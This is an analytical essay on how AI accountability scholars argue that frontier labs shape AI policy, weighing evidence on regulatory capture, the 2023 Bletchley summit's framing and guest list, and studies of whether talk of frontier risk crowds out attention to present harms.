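# AI ethics and accountability scholars on frontier labs' influence over AI policy

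## The critics and their account of how industry power becomes policy influence

AI policy is the set of laws, standards, spending decisions and international agreements that governments use to try to steer artificial intelligence. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of it has concerned general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions in almost any field, and the few companies that train the most capable ones. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They brief ministers, testify before legislatures, sign voluntary commitments (promises to governments that no law enforces) and publish a good deal of the research on the risks of their own products.

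Some researchers think frontier labs have far too much say over AI policy. These accountability scholars study who AI systems harm, who is responsible, and how to hold them to account. Most of their work deals with present harms, meaning harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, wrongful denial of services and poor working conditions. They argue that the labs have drawn governments' attention towards frontier risk, which is severe harm expected from the most capable models, such as large cyberattacks, help with weapons or loss of human control. Their main example is the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

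### Who the critics are

The AI Now Institute has been a base for this work since 2017, when Meredith Whittaker and the scholar Kate Crawford founded it at New York University. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West now direct it, and Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in safety-critical systems, is its chief AI scientist. In 2021 several of its members went to advise the chair's office at the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition. In the autumn of 2026 one of its staff testified before New York's city council, and the institute sent Congress a statement on a jobs and affordability bill. Kak and Myers West describe people in their field as "out-resourced and out-flanked". They are surely right about money, though the critics have also had some access to policymakers.

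Whittaker worked at Google for more than a decade, helped to organise a staff walkout there in 2018, and later became president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. While running the AI Now Institute, she said, "You never see these companies picking ethics over revenue." The institute's *Critics Raise Alarm Over Big Tech’s Most Powerful Tools* includes the comment.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020. She and several colleagues had written a paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about problems with ever larger language models, including biased training text and heavy energy use. Google managers wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru set conditions for doing so, and the company replied that it accepted her resignation. She says that Google fired her. A year later she founded the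 Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do this kind of research outside the companies.

The critics see the episode as a concrete example of how dependence on industry affects research when a finding is unwelcome. Google employed one of the best-known critics of large models, and its managers could decide whether her criticism went out under the company's name. The episode is weaker evidence of suppression, though, because the paper came out a few months later and became one of the most widely read in the field. It shows more clearly how a researcher inside a company may suffer for unwelcome findings.

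### The argument and its terms

The critics have spread their case over reports, essays and talks. Assembled, it has four steps:

1. A few firms control the scarce resources that advanced AI requires.
2. Those resources buy the firms influence over what policymakers discuss.
3. The agenda that results favours frontier risk over present harms.
4. Companies have no rightful claim to such influence.

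A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Many people who think technology companies lobby too effectively, for example, would deny that the lobbying has anything to do with frontier risk.

Agenda-setting, one of the critics' two main terms, is influence over which problems policymakers discuss before anyone drafts a rule. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made the classic point in 1962 that power also works by keeping an issue from coming up at all, which makes agenda-setting hard to observe. When a lobbyist gets a clause deleted, researchers can compare two versions of the text, but they have almost no evidence to examine when a company persuades a minister to hold a meeting about bioweapons instead of welfare algorithms.

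Regulatory capture is a more serious charge, namely that rules or regulators have come to serve the industry they should control. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, on whom *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) relies, distinguishes a broad sense, in which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, from a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate their own regulators. In the broad sense, nearly all effective lobbying is capture, so the term is not much of an accusation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, set a stricter test, under which a policy outcome must go against the public interest and must result from industry influence through an identifiable mechanism. Under this test, even a law that companies wrote is not capture unless it goes against the public interest.

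Capture can also produce either strict rules or weak ones. In the economist George Stigler's 1971 model, established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep competitors out. Later scholars added the case in which industry gets rules that are too weak, or none. In AI policy, investors and rival companies tend to accuse the frontier labs of wanting heavy regulation to shut out competitors, while the accountability scholars mostly fear that regulation of the labs will be too weak.

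### Who owns what AI needs

Kak and Myers West (2023) made the case about resources at length in *2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*, a report published that April with Whittaker among the contributors. They name three advantages that large technology companies hold.

One advantage large companies have is data. Companies that watch the most people have the most information about behaviour, which gives them an edge in building consumer products, and they buy other companies to get more. Another advantage is computing power. Large models need chips, data centres and a small pool of specialists, and costs fall with scale. Only a handful of companies run large enough infrastructure, so everyone else rents it. The AI Now Institute calls start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". Companies that control infrastructure or data can also use that control against customers who compete with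 them. Microsoft, for example, threatened to restrict access to Bing's search data for customers who were developing potential rivals to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

The remaining advantage is geopolitical. US officials and companies increasingly describe AI firms as strategic assets in a race with China, and say policy should support them and never restrain them. Unlike a data centre, this advantage is already an argument about policy, and it helps the companies only if a government believes it. Kak and Myers West have in effect included part of the second step, the influence, in their description of the first. Still, the argument helps explain why the companies' resources matter more in Washington than their price alone would suggest. A government will listen to a company that holds most of the nation's supply of something the government thinks it needs.

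"Big Tech" in this account mainly means Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Only one of these contains a frontier lab of the kind that dominates debates about risk. The account treats OpenAI and Anthropic as dependent on these companies. In the best-known deal of this kind, according to the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, OpenAI got Microsoft's cloud computing at a fraction of the cost, and in return committed to buy billions of dollars of cloud services and share its future revenue. In the institute's *What If Tech Execs Don’t Really Need All These Data Centers?*, Myers West says she thinks it is no accident that the industry settled on very large models during a decade when cloud companies dominated the labs, since those companies can best bear the cost.

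The facts of concentration are largely undisputed, but a lab and the cloud company that hosts it do not necessarily want the same things from government. A cloud company gains from selling computing to anyone, while a lab may gain from rules that bind its competitors. An account of "industry influence" that treats the two as one will miss cases where their interests differ.

### How resources turn into influence

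Kak and Myers West's clearest examples of influence involve policies that industry hollows out. When campaigners in the United States pressed for bans on facial recognition, several technology companies stopped opposing regulation and began to support some version of it. Washington state passed a facial recognition law with Microsoft's backing. The law required audits and consultation with affected groups, although many advocates had wanted to bar the police from using the technology. Companies also accepted that their systems could discriminate, but then treated bias as a technical fault with a technical remedy.

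The AI Now Institute therefore concluded, to the surprise of some of its allies, that reformers were spending too much energy on algorithmic audits, impact assessments and laws giving researchers access to company data. In the institute's view, these measures leave outsiders to find harms with whatever access they can get, while the product stays on sale. They can also take up so much legislative time that outright bans never come to a vote. Kak and Myers West worry similarly about the European Union's move from rights-based to risk-based rules, because talk of "risk" invites voluntary frameworks and technical standards, which industry tends to lead.

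Kak and Myers West would instead shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that they are not doing harm, before release where possible, as makers of food and medicine do. Some uses, such as software that claims to read employees' emotions, would be banned whatever the evidence. This standard is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses, than to a medicine with an intended use to test. Proof on that scale is also expensive, which would favor the established firms in Stigler's account. Kak and Myers West partly address this by pairing the burden of proof with flat prohibitions and stronger competition law. They also wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, arguing that such models carry systemic risks, so their concerns extend to the most capable systems.

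Influence over research takes longer to work. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power and owed little to fundamental scientific breakthroughs. If so, university scientists who want to study modern AI need resources that only companies have, and must either borrow them on the companies' terms or study something else. The companies also make the field's software and programming tools, and so "make the water in which AI research swims", a line of Whittaker's that Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) quote in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. That paper also lists the arrangements she describes: professors who draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name, doctoral places that companies sponsor, and joint grant programmes.

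In this account, industry can gain influence over policy without anyone falsifying a result. Topics that interest companies get the computing power and funding, critics find fewer jobs, and after some years policymakers who want independent advice are choosing among people whose careers ran through the industry. Whittaker compares this with the US military's hold over American science in the Cold War, when the military, as the main funder, shaped what scientists studied and dissenters suffered for it. Her claim that there were no real breakthroughs in AI is contestable, but her argument barely depends on it, because a breakthrough that took ten thousand chips to run would leave university scientists just as dependent on industry.

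Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, whose 2020 study *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces, found that a large majority of the computer science faculty they examined had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. This is a broad measure that counts one small award the same as ten years' salary. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also discusses a 2024 article that called for AI policy based on science and evidence. Five of its seventeen authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had for-profit industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. Birhane and colleagues report that large technology companies have sponsored FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, yet FAccT published their own attack on those companies.

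In 2023 the AI Now Institute thought regulators were ready to act. By June 2025, when it published *Artificial Power*, it judged the political environment bleaker than ever. Gebru and Whittaker were among those who contributed to the report or gave feedback on it. The market had not opened up either, and the main companies were still Microsoft, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the older companies backed.

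The AI Now Institute's 2025 report gives much more room to claims about AI's future than its earlier work did. Its chapter *AI's False Gods* calls the promise of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the argument to end all arguments", because objections to a data centre or a hiring algorithm look petty if AGI is coming whatever anyone does. AGI usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. In 2023 the race with China served mainly as a reason not to regulate, and by 2025 it had become a reason for governments to subsidise the industry. The institute now asks for a "zero trust" agenda, in which no rule depends on companies' goodwill or lets them evaluate themselves, and it puts more hope in organised labour than in government agencies. It also insists that its case holds whether or not AI works well, which is prudent because an argument about who controls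 AI would be vulnerable if it depended on AI being useless.

### Interviews, lobbyists and public comments

To find out whether industry influence works this way in practice, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States, and a few were in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of possible mechanisms of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

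| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, posts and computing | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models, or releasing flattering ones | 9 |
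| Status | Deference to executives' technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events, ties with journalists | 7 |

One interviewee described workshops at which companies help officials decide which harms are salient. A researcher in AI ethics complained that attention to generated text and images lets police, military and surveillance uses go unexamined. Another expert thought that company announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation, because legislators start from what already exists. The expert's examples were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the company's rules for adding safeguards as its models grow more capable, and the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they have all the numbers.

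The interviews give the accountability scholars good support on agenda-setting but are rather awkward for them on two other points. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy. They also mostly heard companies argue against regulation, saying that China will win, that safety and innovation conflict, and that open-source software drives growth. Few described companies seeking strict rules to shut out rivals, and one dismissed the idea, arguing that training runs costing a billion dollars already shut rivals out.

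The study records what experts believe. The researchers did not choose their sample at random, and people may well be more likely to recognise "agenda-setting" on a printed list than to bring it up themselves. The result of 15 out of 17 shows that the view is common among informed people outside the companies, but not whether industry influence changed any bill.

Wei and colleagues cite two direct measures of lobbying activity. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of those at work in 2023. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. The figures come from advocacy groups that campaign against corporate influence, though that is no reason to doubt the arithmetic. But "industry" here covers every kind of company with an interest in AI,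 so the figures do not single out the frontier labs. They also measure lobbying effort, not its effect on policy. They are three years old, and much of the money has since moved into elections. Birhane and colleagues point to a political fund, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

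Two studies from 2026 take a more systematic approach, though neither counts meetings or spending. Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles from their own collection and 75 from Reuters coverage around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits and the EU negotiations that took place in the same months as Bletchley. The results depended heavily on the choice of articles, with lobbying appearing in 40% of those from the researchers' own collection and 3% of those from Reuters. The categories were also hard to apply consistently. Before discussing their disagreements, the two people coding each article had matched exactly on only 21 of the 100. Some of the most frequent "mechanisms" are breaches or strained readings of existing law, which are not obviously influence over policy. The researchers say that they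 do not measure how much capture occurs or what it causes.

Their most interesting result is a set of 11 recurring narratives that accompany it, led by the claim that regulation stifles innovation and by complaints about red tape. None of the 11 is about frontier risk, even though a third of the Reuters sample comes from the months around the Bletchley summit. News reports reveal little about private persuasion, and the coders were looking for arguments that excuse weak rules, so they might have missed a company that talked up catastrophe to shape the rules. Even so, if frontier risk were the industry's main instrument for steering governments, some trace of it would probably appear in these narratives.

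In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied a fully documented channel of influence, the written comments that US agencies invite from anyone when they plan a rule or want advice. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 such requests about AI and extracted the evidence each one cited. At equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This does not fit the theory of capture in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can match.

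Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control of the information regulators see. But they measured what commenters submitted, and other research they review suggests that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, still have disproportionate influence on final rules. A company that has already met officials in person may see no need to cite sources in its comments. Or it may have less influence over AI rules than its critics suppose. Citation counts are consistent with either explanation.

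## How the "frontier" framing shaped the 2023 Bletchley summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government brought ministers, executives and researchers to Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. Accountability scholars see it as the clearest case of frontier labs setting the policy agenda. They argue that the labs supplied the summit's vocabulary, had too many of the seats and determined the outcome. The evidence for these three claims varies greatly in quality, and the critics could easily be right about the vocabulary but wrong about the outcome.

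### Where "frontier AI" came from

For years before the Bletchley summit, British committees and ministers worried mostly about bias, privacy and the dominance of a few technology companies, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of AI regulation in the UK (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI. As late as July 2022 the government was asking regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

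ChatGPT came out four months later, and within a year the same government was hosting a summit about risks that it might earlier have called hypothetical. The agenda clearly changed, but it is harder to tell whether the labs changed it by persuading people or simply by releasing a product that startled them. Politicians also didn't need a lab to give them the idea of catastrophe. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had warned the UN General Assembly about "pink-eyed terminators" in 2019.

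In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology studies at University College London, wrote that the government had let industry set the summit's agenda and that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". He was wrong about the coinage. Making Science Public's blog post *Frontier AI* (2023) traces the phrase to 2018, when Chinese officials and journalists were already using it for research at the leading edge. Those early uses had no particular connection with danger.

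In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere For AI, the research arm of another developer, and a ninth had done the work as a contractor for OpenAI.

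The word "could" matters in this definition because the authors accepted that the models then in use did not seem to have such dangerous capabilities. They argued that regulators should assume the next generation might have them, and could start with models trained using very large amounts of computing power. They wanted safety standards, a duty to register and report, and enforcement, possibly through licences. They thought self-regulation would not be enough, and they wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems too. Given these positions, it seems unlikely that the paper was an attempt to distract governments from present harms.

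Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. In the founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the companies promised to support safety research, identify best practices and share information with governments. Only developers of frontier models could join. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) called the forum perhaps the first true AI lobby. The British government had set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April with £100 million. By September it had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in October it set out the summit's scope in *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023).

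| Date in 2023 | Who defined the term | What counted as frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | Highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety |
| 26 July | Frontier Model Forum | Large models that exceed the most advanced existing ones and can do many kinds of task |
| September | UK taskforce | Highly capable foundation models that could severely threaten public safety and global security |
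| October | UK summit organisers | General-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones and can do many kinds of task |

The taskforce's definition follows a blog post by the Centre for the Governance of AI almost word for word. The summit's definition is close to the Forum's, but it uses "match or exceed" instead of "exceed", so it includes existing models. The government acknowledged building on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors". So the critics are mostly right about the vocabulary, though a think tank influenced it at least as much as any company did.

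A definition like this decides much about a summit before it starts. Software that scores benefit claimants for fraud is usually narrow and technically unremarkable, so it doesn't count as frontier AI, however many people it harms. The people who know the most about frontier models work for the companies that build them.

Gina Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argued that people should reject the term "frontier" altogether. Ritchie and colleagues cite her as objecting that it directs attention to speculative risks to national security. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), published on Schneier on Security, criticizes the metaphor itself, arguing that Americans have long used the idea of an open frontier to excuse land grabs and exploitation, and could use it to excuse the same in AI. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide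 for people who worry about extreme risks, notes that industry had converged on "frontier", and that the word is well received in Washington but has colonial associations for some.

The first objection is that the word "frontier" alarms people, while the second is that it excites them. It probably does both, which may be why it suited the labs. A company that calls its models "frontier" is telling governments that they are dangerous and investors that they are the best available.

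### Why the scope was narrow

The organisers chose to focus on the risks of misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and of losing control over advanced systems. They wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation. They thought these problems should be handled by existing international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and through each country's domestic policy, and that the summit should not duplicate that work. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak explained the focus by saying that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be very serious if it materialised.

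A division of labour is a reasonable justification, and CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an assessment from a Washington think tank, gives it some support. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Nigeria and Indonesia, belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, where governments were already discussing AI. But this can also be used against the organisers, because most of the nine had no seat in the forums to which Britain was referring discrimination and job losses. Bletchley would have been a rare chance to discuss those problems with them. At home, the government had left present harms to existing regulators and asked them to regulate lightly.

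### The guest list

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak calling the event "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data, organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the largest American and European union federations signed. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that the signatories objected to a "closed door event" focused on remote existential risks when people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. They argued that dealing with today's problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones, and did not ask the government to drop frontier risk. Above all, they demanded that the communities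 most exposed to AI's harms have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

Amnesty International's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) is more direct in its accusation that the agenda "clearly favours interests of the tech industry". Amnesty also pointed out that Sunak had promoted AI a week earlier as a way to catch benefit cheats.

The government had planned a small meeting. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), the organiser Matt Clifford intended to divide the places roughly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. The attendance list, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries besides the host:

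| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 |
| Governments | 27 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 |

Industry therefore had 40 entries, exactly a third of the total and slightly fewer than academia and civil society. Many of the 40 were not frontier labs or similar companies. They included Sony, the security firm Darktrace, and Conjecture, a small company whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, also accused the big companies of capturing the summit. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 and found that half of the 40 were headquartered in the United States.

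The 46 are also a mixed group. They include the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, but also the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for AI Safety, which work on catastrophic risk, and Cohere for AI, which belongs to a company. Many are universities. The list includes no trade unions and none of the three organisers of the open letter. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* quotes an attendee from the non-profit REAL ML who asked why the civil society groups in a supposedly global conversation were mostly American and British. Most of the campaign groups in London that week met at the British Library instead.

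A count of organisations does not show who spoke or was listened to, and the balance changed on the second day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official statement on that day's testing session, names the leaders of ten countries and the European Union alongside ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The complaint that companies were over-represented is strongest for this session. For the guest list as a whole, the absence of workers and of people already harmed by AI systems is a better-founded complaint than the number of companies.

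### What people said inside

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute attended both days at Bletchley and told the second day's meeting that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she argued that everyone at the summit assumed that larger models were more capable and that larger models were coming. Her main point was that a safety policy that accepts this growth as inevitable also accepts that the few companies with the chips, cloud computing and data will grow more powerful. She added that people with "direct conflicts of interest in the outcome" should not be driving the discussion.

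Sunak had just announced that companies would let governments help test new models before release. Kak welcomed independent testing but called the consensus fragile until legislators wrote it into law. She asked why a developer would change a product in ways that hurt its profits, whether evaluators would have the money, access and legal protection to do the job, and what would happen to a company whose model failed. The testing would not cover systems already on sale, which had known effects on jobs and privacy. She also asked "safety for whom", because a laboratory test shows little about how a model affects people when their insurer or police force uses it.

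She went further in a press comment that the AI Now Institute reproduces, saying, "There has been a complete industry capture of this conversation." She warned that if industry set the tone, regulation would entrench its interests.

"Complete" is too strong if taken literally. According to CSIS, delegates discussed four groups of risks, one of which covered the effects of AI spreading through society, including bias, lost jobs and concentrated economic power. The UK Government's own discussion paper for the summit has headings on the concentration of market power in AI and on developers' weak incentives to reduce risk. US Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking at the American embassy on the first day, asked whether it is not "existential for him" when a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan. Kak quoted the remark the next day.

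The companies also disagreed with each other. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and described a polite but fundamental disagreement about what the problem was in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Fear of catastrophe dominated some discussions, but Meta had sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to argue that the dangers were overblown. Meta also had an interest at stake, as CSIS reports that delegates were generally suspicious of models anyone can download and mostly had Meta's Llama 2 in mind. Martin judged the summit a success and thought the government had managed a difficult balance "reasonably well", but he named regulatory capture by the technology giants as one of three challenges it left behind.

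### What the governments agreed

The Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries and the European Union, covers more than future catastrophe. Its signatories recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, but they also listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the matters that need attention. One would expect a narrower text if the labs had captured the outcome. Stilgoe, who had accused the government of handing the agenda to industry, said he was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks.

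*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* is broad mostly in its opening paragraphs. The signatories committed to work together on studying frontier risks and developing policies on them, an agenda closer to what the critics had predicted than the text as a whole was. The declaration gives frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encourages them to be transparent about their plans.

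The Bletchley summit produced no binding rules for companies. *Frontier AI, power and the public interest*, by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, finds the voluntary promises and light-touch safety institutes of this period badly out of proportion to the accompanying talk of historic transformation. Yet it is not clear that the labs got what they wanted, since lab employees had put their names to a paper in July that proposed registration and possibly licences, and the summit produced neither. Companies may have supported such rules because they did not expect to get them, or because licences would have kept out competitors. But accepting both explanations makes it hard to test whether the labs captured policy, because strict rules and weak rules would then equally count as evidence of capture.

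A simpler explanation for the weak outcome is that British governments had preferred light regulation of AI since at least 2017, under several prime ministers and long before officials began using the term "frontier". Sunak said before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate, and called this "a point of principle". A government with that outlook would probably have chosen voluntary commitments whatever the labs told it. The labs may have affected which risks the commitments covered, but there is little evidence that they are the reason the commitments were voluntary.

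### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Kak ended her remarks by saying she hoped the next summits, in South Korea and France, would take place in "a very different room", with more of the people AI affects and a programme designed to contest concentrated power.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 mostly continued Bletchley's approach. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would publish a framework explaining which severe risks it would look for and what it would do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines these documents. The companies set their own thresholds, so Kak's objection to voluntary testing applies more strongly here. The "frontier" vocabulary had also become established. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* takes its definition of a frontier model from the British government's papers for Seoul,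 so wording close to an industry forum's had passed through a government into academic research.

France changed the agenda at the February 2025 summit in Paris, which it called the AI Action Summit. It invited far more people and put work and public-interest AI on the programme, which was much closer to what the open letter had asked for. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France at the summit. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a pivot to "boosterism".

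The accountability scholars did not see the new climate as an improvement. Four months after the Paris summit, the AI Now Institute published its bleak 2025 report. India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Like every other summit since Bletchley, it did not have "safety" in its title.

The Paris summit fits poorly with the narrower version of the critics' argument, that talk of frontier risk was the main source of the companies' influence. If it had been, their influence should have shrunk once governments lost interest in the subject. Instead, governments turned to investment and growth, where companies that can fund data centres have at least as much to offer them as they do on safety. This is consistent with the critics' broader argument that the companies' influence comes from their resources. It also suggests that widening the agenda does little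 to reduce that influence if the same companies still hold the chips and capital.

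## Whether attention to frontier risk crowds out present harms

The claim that talk of frontier risk crowds out present harms took its current form in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and her co-authors objected, calling it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" (quoted in Axbom 2023). They also complained that such language makes a system seem to act by itself, when its builders are responsible.

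DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* responds to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development and cited their research. It supports some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but says "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow them, as Fox Business reports in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. It asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author who had moved from Google to the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

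A few weeks later Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google to warn that AI could learn to destroy humanity. He said on television that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker replied in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* that present harms are existential for the people who suffer them. She called the danger Hinton warned of "war-game hypotheticals about a thing that is largely kind of made up" and said people can still unplug the servers. Her main worry was that talk of machines taking over hides how few corporations control the technology.

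Whittaker argues that worry about one danger uses up worry about another, and that frontier risk is imaginary. The argument depends heavily on the second claim, because if frontier risk is real, it deserves some attention even if other problems then get less.

Some AI executives, whom the accountability scholars would not count as allies, have made the same argument. In November 2023 Meta's Nick Clegg warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, had already called debates about extinction an absurd use of everyone's time. Neither seems to have believed that talk of catastrophe serves every company that builds large models.

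Attention to frontier risk could crowd out present harms in at least three areas: what the public worries about, where money and official effort go, and which laws pass. The evidence is best on public worry and thinnest on money and official effort.

### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments involved 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favourable result afterwards.

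Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential risk, another only about present harms, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

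Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of present harms is the test of distraction:

| What participants rated about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | P-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
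| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, and researchers usually treat values under 0.05 as significant. The correction accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. Only one of the seven estimates points towards distraction. It narrowly misses the threshold, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The only estimate that is clearly significant after the correction is an increase. Regardless of what the headlines said, participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential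 ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which frightened people forget about bias and job losses. But participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could give all of them high marks, whereas crowding out happens when somebody has to choose between them. The participants also read five headlines in one sitting rather than three years of them. Hoes herself was careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

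Other evidence about the public supports the same conclusion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If extinction warnings barely hold people's attention, they are unlikely to draw it away from present harms.

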